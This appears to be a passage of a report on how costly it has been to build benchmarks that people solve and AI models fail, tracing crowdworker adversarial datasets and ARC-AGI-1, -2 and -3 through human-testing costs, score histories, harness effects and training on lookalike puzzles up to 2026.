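Reading comprehension questions were far cheaper at first. *Beat the AI* spent about $27,000, including the training of workers, and produced 36,000 questions that beat a model, at 75 cents each, or a little under 90 cents after excluding the questions that nobody else could answer. By the time of *Models in the Loop*, 81 minutes of writing at an illustrative $10 an hour would have come to $13.50, before anyone checked the result. The two projects used different procedures, which affects the comparison, but the increase is consistent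 with Kiela and colleagues' prediction that expenses would probably rise from round to round as models became more robust.

Their summary of error rates is harder to use. It gives 33 percent for inference, 34 for reading comprehension, 35 for sentiment (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and 44 for hate speech, with a warning that differences in the models and the writing interface make the tasks hard to compare. The inference figure can't be an average over the 170,294 examples listed beside it, because nearly all of these come from Adversarial NLI, where the rate was 9.5 percent. The hate speech figure is also higher than the 36.6 percent that Vidgen and colleagues report for the same 41,255 messages. The table above therefore uses the figures from the individual projects.

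### How the failures aged

Retraining a model on the same data can remove some of its failures, because training involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their three models this way and tested the new copies on questions that the originals had always failed. The new copies of BERT gave exactly the right answer to about 20 percent of these questions, those of RoBERTa to 16 percent and those of BiDAF to 11 percent. A typical person matched the reference answer exactly on only about 60 percent, so the original BERT had failed roughly a third of the questions a person could get right because of chance in its training.

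To follow the remaining failures over several years, one needs to know how people do on the same questions, since a question that nobody can answer will defeat new models forever. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, built a measure called AdvScore for this purpose. It starts from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to estimate the skill of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The chance that a person or model answers a question correctly is

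**P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))**

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question and γ is how sharply the question separates the skilled from the unskilled. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance.

For each question, the researchers take the chance of success for a representative skilled person and subtract that of a representative skilled model, "skilled" meaning above the average of one's own group. The difference is the margin, μ. They reduce it if experts disagree about the question, which suggests that it is ambiguous, and increase it if the question is good at telling skill levels apart:

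**AdvScore = μ ÷ (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)**

Here δ is the disagreement, and κ, between 0 and 1, is how well a question separates skill levels. A dataset's score is the average over its questions. The score is positive when skilled people still have the advantage and negative when skilled models do.

Sung and colleagues applied this to four datasets, using 9,347 human responses and ten models released between 2020 and 2024. One dataset was the trivia questions from *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), whose writers could see a model's predictions and which words had led to them. They had the highest score of the four against the models of 2020, but lost much of it over the next four years, ending at 0.13. Two other datasets had had negative scores since 2022. FM2, a set of true-or-false claims from a 2021 fact-checking game, ended at −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of general-knowledge questions published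 in 2022, ended at −0.21. Many of Bamboogle's questions join two simple facts, such as which US state is the second largest and what its capital is.

AdvQA, the researchers' own collection, did best, with a score of 0.31 and the smallest decline. In one question, the solver had to name the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. People answered "Putin", and GPT-4 answered "Russia". The question writers had worked in spring 2023 against much weaker models, so people working against a weak model can still find questions that stronger models fail. Models most often struggled with common sense and multi-step reasoning.

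These results apply more to trivia enthusiasts than to people in general. Sung and colleagues found that crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous questions, so they recruited expert trivia writers and had an editor and the players remove bad questions, which reduced the set from 399 questions to 182. The players in their live contests were teams of three or four trivia experts. AdvQA's margin of 17 percentage points is therefore an advantage for skilled people and does not show that most people would find the questions easy. The negative scores are more informative, because they mean that even above-average people had fallen behind the models.

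The datasets lasted from less than a year to more than six years, with no sign that the more expensive ones lasted longer. Kiela and colleagues had hoped that failures found against live models would make longer-lasting benchmarks and so justify their price. This did not hold for FM2 and Bamboogle, but it did for *Trick Me If You Can* and AdvQA, at least until 2024. Sung and colleagues tested no models from 2025 or 2026.

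### Where the record stops

The usable figures for effort end in 2022, and there seems to be no published repeat of these crowdworker searches against a general-purpose model from 2025 or 2026. Finding out how many attempts it takes to find a new failure today would require having people test a current model and counting their attempts.

The nearest recent work is *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), in which people and language models rewrote statements to fool a classifier that sorts truthful statements from deceptive ones, and 349 raters judged whether the rewrites still fit the originals. The target was a specialized program rather than a frontier model, and people do not find it easy to spot written lies.

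Expense is one likely reason for the gap. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a project on Tibetan, notes the high labor cost of having people think up and write adversarial texts, so it has software generate them and people select the good ones. At the rate recorded against ELECTRA, 1,000 verified failures would take about 1,350 hours of unaided writing. Against a 2026 model, they could take many times longer, or much less time if writers used today's models to suggest questions. The figures from 2019 to 2022 are not enough to tell which.

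## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: from one author's puzzles to tasks tested on 400 people

Work on the ARC puzzles continued after the crowdworker records ended. Chollet released the first set, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, and ARC Prize released the second, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The two sets share a format, so comparing them shows what it took to find puzzles that people could solve and models could not, before and after models learned to reason step by step.

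### The format

A puzzle contains a few pairs of colored grids, usually two to five, and at least one grid without a partner. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid with every cell correct. That grid can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colors.

One ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, number e3721c99, shows colored rectangles and other shapes, all with holes in them. The rectangles are a key, and the solver must give each shape the color of the rectangle with the same number of holes. No text explains this rule, so the solver has to work it out from the example pairs. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, at least two people had solved this puzzle and no frontier reasoning model had. ARC Prize found that on puzzles like this one, models looked for symmetry and tried mirroring but did not assign meaning to the symbols.

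The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which children have by about age four. This includes counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, but not language or facts about the world. ARC Prize chooses the puzzles by the rule "easy for humans, hard for AI" and contrasts them with benchmarks that test expert knowledge.

### One author, then a team

Chollet wrote all the ARC-AGI-1 tasks by hand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he stated that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without training. However, only two people took the official test of the hidden tasks. They scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them they solved every task.

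In a larger outside study, *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the 800 public tasks to 1,729 crowdworkers. Each task went to 10 to 12 people, who had three attempts at it. The average score was 76 percent on the 400 training tasks and 64 percent on the 400 evaluation tasks, which are harder. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person. But only 22 of the evaluation tasks were solved by everyone who tried them, and about one participant in six solved none of the evaluation tasks they saw. LeGris and colleagues caution that these averages reflect how crowdworkers perform at a given rate of pay, which may be well below what people can do.

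ARC-AGI-1 was therefore less uniformly easy than the two original testers made it look. Of the 400 evaluation tasks, people with two attempts each still solved 225 that one of the best systems of the time, built on GPT-4o, did not. The system solved two that no participant did.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that work on a second version began in late 2021, partly because many of the original puzzles could be solved by brute force. The best entry in the first public contest, in 2020, solved 20 percent of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49 percent, mostly by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fitted the examples. ARC Prize removed from the new evaluation sets every task that a 2020 entry had solved. The new puzzles have larger grids and often involve several combined rules, a rule that changes with context,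 or symbols like the rectangles with holes. ARC Prize designed many of them after studying where reasoning models failed, so the second version was partly a search for tasks that particular models fail, which the first could not have been because there were no reasoning models in 2019.

The team also tested far more people, bringing 407 members of the public to a conference room for a total of 515 paid 90-minute sessions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that they tried 1,417 candidate tasks. The team kept only tasks that met the two-solver bar. At this stage, one correct grid was enough for a puzzle with several grids to complete, but two testers later completed every task in the evaluation sets. The team then sorted the tasks into three evaluation sets of 120, with average human scores within a percentage point of each other. One set is public. ARC Prize uses the second, "semi-private"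 set to test commercial models and reserves the third for the final scores of its contests.

The human average depends on which tasks it includes. Testers succeeded on 62 percent of their attempts at all the candidate tasks and 66 percent of their attempts at the tasks that were kept, or 75 percent if each kept task counts equally. But the easiest tasks went into a separate training set, which ARC Prize does not use for scoring. The launch announcement lists the average tester's score as 60 percent, next to the models' scores on the semi-private set, so 60 percent is probably the fairest figure to compare with a model's.

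Fees and bonuses for the people who tested ARC-AGI-2 must have come to around $100,000, or about $280 for each of the 360 evaluation tasks. The best model at launch failed about 96 percent of the tasks, so nearly all of this money went toward verified failures. A verified failure in Adversarial NLI cost much less, perhaps $10.50 in total. The $280 includes testing for some tasks that ended up in the training set, but leaves out more than three years of work on the puzzles themselves.

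The increase from two testers to 407 mostly reflects a better human check and is weak evidence about whether failures had become scarce. The share of new puzzle ideas dropped because a model could already solve them would be more useful, but the technical report does not give it. The nearest substitute is the 49 percent of old hidden tasks that the 2020 programs solved. If the unused puzzles left over from the first version were similar, about half were no longer worth including even before reasoning models existed.

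### Half a minute or five minutes?

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its next benchmark, reports that people took an average of about 30 seconds to solve a task in the first version and 300 seconds in the second. The published measurements don't support a tenfold increase, which would mean that "easy" had changed its meaning between versions.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues measured a median of 2.2 minutes for a success and an average of 2.7 minutes, about half of the 300 seconds. For ARC-AGI-1, LeGris and colleagues measured an average of 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the training tasks and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the evaluation tasks. People spent much of this time drawing the answer. When LeGris and colleagues counted only the longer pauses of people who succeeded, as a rough measure of thinking time, they got 66 seconds for the training tasks and 97 seconds for the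 evaluation tasks. In the Scientific American interview, Kamradt gave figures of five seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and a minute or two for ARC-AGI-2.

People spent longer on ARC-AGI-1 tasks in one study than on ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the other, but ARC-AGI-1 surely doesn't take longer to solve. The ARC-AGI-1 crowdworkers usually had only five tasks to do in 90 minutes, and earned most of their pay whether or not they succeeded. The ARC-AGI-2 testers also had 90 minutes, but they attempted about 26 grids per session on average and earned $5 for each success, so they had reason to work fast and skip anything that looked hard. Nobody seems to have timed the same people on both versions.

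The average scores also don't show whether ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people. ARC Prize's announcement lists human averages of 64.2 percent on the first version and 60 percent on the second, but the first figure gives crowdworkers three attempts, while models and the later testers got two. With two attempts, the crowdworkers averaged 60.2 percent, almost the same as the later testers. The later testers came in person and had more reason to get the answers right, so the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles could still be harder.

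Chollet and colleagues write that people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly, while all ARC-AGI-2 tasks require some deliberate thought. They also found no clear relationship between testers' scores and their occupation, programming skill or experience with puzzles. So ARC-AGI-2 is still easy in that it needs no training, but people can't solve most of its puzzles at a glance, and an average tester gets four in ten wrong. Some of those errors may reflect ambiguity rather than difficulty. Certain tasks have more than one reasonable reading, which is partly why ARC Prize allows two attempts.

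This affects how hard tasks are to find, because a searcher who can use puzzles that take a few minutes has many more to choose from than one who needs puzzles that take a few seconds. ARC-AGI-2 is therefore not evidence that failures on the simplest puzzles were as easy to find in 2025 as in 2019. Such failures still occurred, though, as the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in 2025, run at its medium setting, failed 47 percent of the semi-private tasks from ARC-AGI-1.

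### How long each version lasted

The table shows the main scores on both versions. The ARC-AGI-2 scores for the 2020 and 2024 contest winners come from later tests of the same programs. Chollet and colleagues treat any ARC-AGI-2 score below 5 percent as noise.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | 20% | 1.6% |
| Early 2024 | Best system | 34% | – |
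| Late 2024 | Contest winner | 53.5% | 2.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 76% to 88% | about 4% (estimate) |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 (as released, medium setting) | 53% | 3% |
| November 2025 | Contest winner | – | 24% |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | – | 54% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | – | 91.25% |
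| | *Average human tester* | *64%* | *60%* |

The o3 preview was the first frontier model to outscore the average human on ARC-AGI-1, in December 2024, five years after the puzzles came out. The released version of o3 scored below the human average.

When models passed the average human on ARC-AGI-2 depends on whether a model with a harness counts. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. In late 2025 the company Poetiq built one for ARC puzzles that has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and corrects the errors. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq passed the 60 percent human average on the public tasks that November, and reached 75 percent in December with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On hidden tasks, ARC Prize (2025) verified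 a lower score of 54 percent for the harness with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31 percent without it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85 percent by February 2026, so frontier models passed the average human at most about eleven months after ARC-AGI-2 was released.

The contests took longer because entries have to run without an internet connection on limited hardware, which rules out the leading commercial models. In 2025 the best entry scored 24 percent. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25 percent on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 percent target and that all the winning programs are open source. ARC Prize had already decided to make this the last official contest to use ARC-AGI-2.

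ARC-AGI-2 cost far more to make than ARC-AGI-1 but kept frontier models below the average human for only about a fifth as long. This does not mean its puzzles were worse, because how long a benchmark lasts also depends on the state of AI when it comes out. The winners of the 2020 and 2024 contests scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-2, so if Chollet had released the same puzzles in 2019, they would probably have lasted until late 2025. Instead, they came out three months after o3, when reasoning models were improving quickly and the largest AI companies were starting to report their ARC scores.

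Old methods also solved some of the new puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13 percent of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of less than a hundredth of a cent each. Chollet and colleagues had aimed to make the puzzles resist computationally intensive search. Case and Danger's search is better guided than the brute force of 2020, but its result still suggests that about one puzzle in eight requires less of a solver than its makers intended.

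### Practice on lookalikes

ARC Prize's explanation for the rapid rise in scores would make the rise less impressive. Chollet's original design assumed that neither the solver nor its developer knew anything about the hidden tasks. Each task was unique, so memorizing the public ones would not help. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this protection no longer works against reasoning models, even if nobody leaks a hidden task.

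A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC style, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model can then repeat the process. After millions of such puzzles, most hidden tasks will resemble something the model has practiced, so it will have much less to work out during the test. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described the format as able to express abstract concepts in "unlimited variations", which helps both people who write test puzzles and developers who generate practice material.

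The method works only if the hidden tasks are similar to the public ones. One complaint about the first version was that its public tasks seemed easier than its private ones, so a public score was a poor guide to a private one. The team fixed this in ARC-AGI-2 by matching its sets for human difficulty and treating them as samples from the same population, which also made practice on the public tasks better preparation for the hidden ones.

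ARC Prize's main evidence comes from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model the grids as arrays of numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying that the numbers stood for colors. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, matching the colors ARC puzzles use for those numbers. ARC Prize concludes that ARC data must be well represented in the model's training.

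That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't establish the larger claim. Chollet's puzzles had been public for six years, along with contest programs and papers about them, and a model could have learned the colors from any of these without seeing any generated puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, their report on that year's contest, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they can't tell whether the training was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

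The contest provides better evidence that lookalikes can raise scores. The 2025 winners, a team from the chipmaker Nvidia, trained a small model heavily on generated puzzles, and further on the examples in each new task. They scored 24 percent, while systems that had led the field a year earlier scored about 3 percent. This does not show how much of the gain came from the generated puzzles, or that Google or any other company did the same.

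Poetiq found that many of the models it used scored lower on hidden tasks than on public ones, which suggests that the models had seen the public tasks or their answers. Practice on similar puzzles is a different problem. It should raise scores on both sets about equally, so a hidden set of the usual kind cannot detect it. Finding out whether a model has learned to solve new puzzles or only puzzles of this type requires testing it on a type it has not practiced.

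Chollet and his co-authors connect this to jaggedness. They think reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and a computer can check the answers, and poorly elsewhere, while people can reason about things they know little about. If so, a company can remove a weakness by paying for training material and a way of checking answers, but other weaknesses will remain until someone pays to remove them too. Finding failures would then become increasingly expensive in the formats that companies had worked on and stay cheap in the rest.

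### Hidden tasks of another kind

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers must now make their hidden tasks different in kind from any public examples. Chollet could invent one format, write 1,000 puzzles in it, publish most of them and keep the others hidden. But if models can practice on anything that resembles the public puzzles, another hundred hidden puzzles in the same style add little, and designers need new kinds of rules. Kamradt had already said that finding a whole domain of failures is much harder than finding isolated ones.

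Using hidden tasks that differ in kind from the public ones also makes it harder to check that people find them easy. A matched public set let researchers estimate their hidden score in advance and let ARC Prize use the same human baseline for both sets. Without one, the designers have to show separately that people find the hidden tasks no harder than the public ones. Otherwise, a model's lower score on the hidden set could mean either that the tasks are harder or that the model failed to generalize.

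Hidden sets also become less reliable with use. ARC Prize used the same 100 private tasks in all four contests from 2020 to 2024, and estimates that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about what worked. Testing commercial models exposes the semi-private tasks to the companies that run those models. Anyone who needs both a new kind of task and regular replacements has to spend much more than Chollet did in 2019.

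There is some evidence that new kinds of task that humans can solve and frontier models fail could still be found. In March 2026, after Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, frontier models scored below 1 percent on ARC Prize's new interactive games, which human testers could solve. This result is consistent with the models having become good at grid puzzles through practice. But the games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles never tested, so even models that had learned to solve unfamiliar puzzles might have failed them.

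## ARC-AGI-3: a game studio's 135 environments, matched by a model within six months

On March 25, 2026, ARC Prize moved from grid puzzles to small video games, which it calls environments. There are 135 of them, and *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as handcrafted by a team of human designers, with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The accompanying paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, explains how the team made and tested them, so it shows more about the cost of finding such tasks than the records of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 do.

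### What a player has to work out

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 across the 25 public games. The first level is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

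In the game cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover what both keys do, notice a pattern in the top-left corner, and realize that the aim is to copy it. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 learned what the two keys did within six moves but never put the facts together, and scored zero.

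The designers could not use letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". The games' public names are four-character codes, so that players learn nothing about a game from its name.

### From idea to finished game

ARC Prize set up its own game studio. The paper credits a lead designer and eight developers, and thanks nine more. Each game went through four stages. A developer described the idea, and the team reviewed it before anyone wrote code. The developer then built a prototype for colleagues to play. Members of the public tested the next version. If enough of them could finish it, the team assigned the game to one of three sets: 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for the contest. Developers were most productive when they worked on three or four games at once, because ideas,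 programming and testing moved at different speeds.

Thinking up new games was often harder than programming them, according to the paper. ARC Prize made it harder still by requiring each game to differ from existing video games and from all the games the studio had already made, a list that grew with every new game.

To check whether two games were too similar, the team compared a program that solved both with two separate programs that each solved one. If the single program was at most half the combined length of the other two, the games were probably too similar. For example, if each game takes 200 lines to solve, the pair fails only if 200 lines or fewer can solve both, so that the second game adds nothing to the solution of the first. The test therefore catches near-duplicates but lets through games that share a good deal. The paper does not report how many ideas failed the test, or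 whether ideas came more slowly toward the end, which would have been direct evidence about the cost of finding new tasks.

The team also checked for games that a player could win by luck. Software made up to a million random moves, and the team required that these solve no level after the first. The team also mapped the positions a player could reach and required that random play have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a level. First levels could be easier, and in a game called ls20 the chance is 1 in 355. A preview contest in the summer of 2025 had shown why these checks were needed. The winning program, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 percent on hidden games mainly by predicting which moves would change the picture and trying as many of them as it could.

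The human tests took place three days a week in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for up to 30 minutes, and at least two had to finish every level on their first encounter with it. If fewer did, ARC Prize sent the game back to its developer, who could see from completion rates and replays where people got stuck.

None of the four stages required a frontier model to fail. ARC Prize tried models on early games, but it had little need to filter out games that models could win, because at launch they could win almost none. It tested 414 candidates and kept 135, about one in three. That ratio reflects how hard it is to make a good game that people can finish, and doesn't measure how rare the models' weaknesses were. Some of the other 279 candidates may be early versions of games that ARC Prize revised and kept.

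### The bill for testing people and models

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of one human attempt at about $12.78, based on a $115 fee for a session of nine games. At that rate, ten attempts at each of the 135 games would have cost about $17,000.

The actual bill was probably about four times as high. The paper lists 486 participants and fees of $115 to $140. If each person came once, the fees came to $56,000 to $68,000. With the $5 bonus for each game solved, the total would have been $60,000 to $75,000, or roughly $450 to $550 for each game that ARC Prize kept.

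About half of the 2,893 recorded attempts were at candidate environments outside the final set, which explains much of the difference. Participants also averaged only six recorded attempts each, instead of nine. ARC Prize excluded attempts of 30 moves or fewer and sessions in which people rushed between games to collect bonuses, but it presumably still paid those participants.

The human check for ARC-AGI-2 cost about $280 per puzzle, less than the check for each ARC-AGI-3 game. But the public games average seven levels each, and checking a level cost less than checking a puzzle.

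ARC Prize has not published what it spent on design, but it was almost certainly more than it spent on the human tests. If eight developers had worked from the July 2025 preview until the launch, at an assumed $8,000 a month each, they would have earned about $500,000 in total, or $3,800 per game. That is about seven times the cost of the human tests.

Running a model is expensive too. In September 2026, ARC Prize paid between $17,332 and $49,791 for each run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games, depending on the settings. That is $315 to $905 per game, or 25 to 70 times the price of one human attempt. Each run cost at least $17,000, which would have paid for ten human attempts at each of the 135 games at the basic rate.

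The most expensive run, which had reasoning turned off, cost $49,791 and scored 35.2 percent. A run with the same harness at the highest reasoning setting cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 percent. A model that can solve a game finishes in fewer moves, so testing a model that fails can cost more than testing one that succeeds.

### How many people finished

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the number of attempts and full solutions for each public game. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. Only six of the 25 games had completion rates above 50 percent, and another four had rates of exactly 50 percent.

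All 25 games count as easy for humans by the two-of-ten standard. About three-quarters of the games would fail a standard that required most people to solve them. The share that fails would probably be higher among the hidden games, because ARC Prize made them significantly harder than the public ones for both people and AI.

These figures make the games look harder than they are, because a player who completes every level but the last is counted as not finishing. In bp35, ten of the 14 players completed at least six of the nine levels. Many people also gave up early. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes out of an allowed 30, and people who quit lost only a $5 bonus.

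The testers were ordinary members of the public. In the Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that a large fraction of them were unemployed or underemployed, and contrasted them with the PhD-level experts whom many benchmarks use for comparison. The tests show that people can learn unfamiliar rules without training, but not that the average person can finish most of the games.

### Scoring by the number of moves

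ARC-AGI-3 measures how many moves a model makes as well as whether it succeeds. ARC Prize regards intelligence as efficiency at learning new things, and wanted to give little credit to a program that tries everything until something works. The score for a completed level is:

**level score = (human moves ÷ model moves)²**

If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and the model takes 100, the model is a tenth as efficient and scores 1 percent. Taking twice the human number of moves scores 25 percent. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first. The model has unlimited time to think between moves.

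At launch, the human baseline for each level was the second-best performance among the testers. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median among testers who had completed the level, because it had found a level where an early choice, made without the necessary information, could rule out the shortest solution. The second-best player on that level might have been lucky. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent. Previously, a player who beat the baseline on every level but one could not get a perfect score for the game.

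The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, enough to reorder the models at the bottom of the scale, where the differences are too small to mean much. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first at launch, with 0.37 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 third, with 0.25. In the revised table, Opus leads with 0.50 percent, followed by Gemini with 0.40. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.20 percent, although the new rules are more lenient.

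Critics on Hacker News correctly objected that the headline comparison, 100 percent for humans and under 1 percent for AI, used two different measures. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, while the models' figure also depends on efficiency. One commenter asked what an AI would score if it copied the moves of a randomly chosen tester. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) later gave an approximate answer, estimating that the average tester scored 48 percent.

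Another commenter complained that a score of 5 percent could mean solving a few games well or all of them slowly. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so a model that finishes every level just before the cutoff scores one-fifth squared, or 4 percent. The first models scored below 1 percent, so they must have failed to finish most levels.

The new baseline does not fully resolve the criticism. It is the median among testers who finished a level, and only two of 12 finished the last level of sp80. Late levels also carry the most weight, so the score depends heavily on comparisons with the more successful players.

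### Five months from failure to parity

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The provider's harness uses the features that the model's maker supplies for long tasks.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
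| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The top score jumped again in the summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent, about four times the previous record.

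To score 99.9 percent, GPT-6 Astra must have finished every level of all 55 games, since missing the final level of even one game would have lowered its score by more than a tenth of a point. Runs at other settings with the same harness scored between 96.7 and 98.6 percent. In one of these runs, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

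ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another system. That system completed 143 of the 183 public levels and needed no more moves than the human baseline on 66 percent of the levels it completed.

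Between March and September, the cost of finding a failure rose from about the price of making one game to the price of making dozens, if a studio could find one at all. In March, nearly every game that passed the human check was also a verified failure. By September, a studio could have made another 55 games of the same kind and found that Astra, with its provider's harness, finished them all.

The games also stayed difficult for less time than the puzzles had. Frontier models scored below the average human on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, on ARC-AGI-2 for at most eleven months, and on ARC-AGI-3 for a little over five months after its release, although AI developers had been able to study the ARC-AGI-3 format since the preview eight months before the release.

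This happened even though ARC Prize had followed its own advice and made the hidden games different in kind from the public ones. A model trained only on imitations of the public games would have met many unfamiliar rules in the semi-private set. The scores can't rule out that a company trained its models on a much more varied collection of games. But someone who learns to play new games by practicing many different ones has a broader skill than someone who has practiced only one kind of puzzle.

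Small models that run without an internet connection are further behind. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with a score of 72.56 percent on the private games and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

### Failures that belonged to the harness

In July, when GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score of 7.8 percent, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether such low scores might be a "fleeting artifact" that better memory would remove. Later that month, OpenAI traced part of the problem to the software that ran the test.

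OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, and had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary when a conversation grows too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. In one game where no frontier model had solved any level after the first, Sol finished all six levels.

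This offers another possible explanation for some of the failures ARC Prize had examined in May. It had studied 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and attributed their failures to the models. For example, it found that they could complete a level without learning the game. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The next level required it to push and match shapes, and it never recovered. A player who keeps losing their train of thought could easily make this kind of mistake. Other errors look more like the model's own, such as when GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the old arcade game *Breakout*.

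Better models mattered at least as much as better memory. With the standard harness, the top OpenAI score rose 55 points in under two months, from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra. Switching Astra to the provider's harness added 37 points. Even with reasoning turned off, the same switch raised Astra's score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent, so retained private reasoning can't be the only thing that helped. The rest of the gain presumably came from keeping a better record of the game.

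Custom software can raise scores even further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens on screen, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 98.98 percent. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers replayed any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 13.3 percent on the same games with the official harness, and the researchers did not retrain it.

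ARC Prize objects that a score achieved with a harness built for these games measures the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the games, then tested those harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 percent on a version of tr87 but stayed at zero on bp35. The paper cites this as clear evidence that special harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games.

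The evidence is weaker than that. The Decoder describes tr87 as a game the researchers knew, but it is not one of the three games the paper lists, so the harness may well have carried over to it. bp35 is one of the hardest games for people too, and only two of 14 finished it. The comparison would be more convincing if the two games were equally hard.

The provider's harness is the fairest because it comes closest to the conditions the human testers had. The testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so discarding a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage they didn't have. They also had no computer to write programs on, so systems that write code are a poor comparison. Chollet has accepted that general-purpose settings are fair if they are available to everyone and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses.

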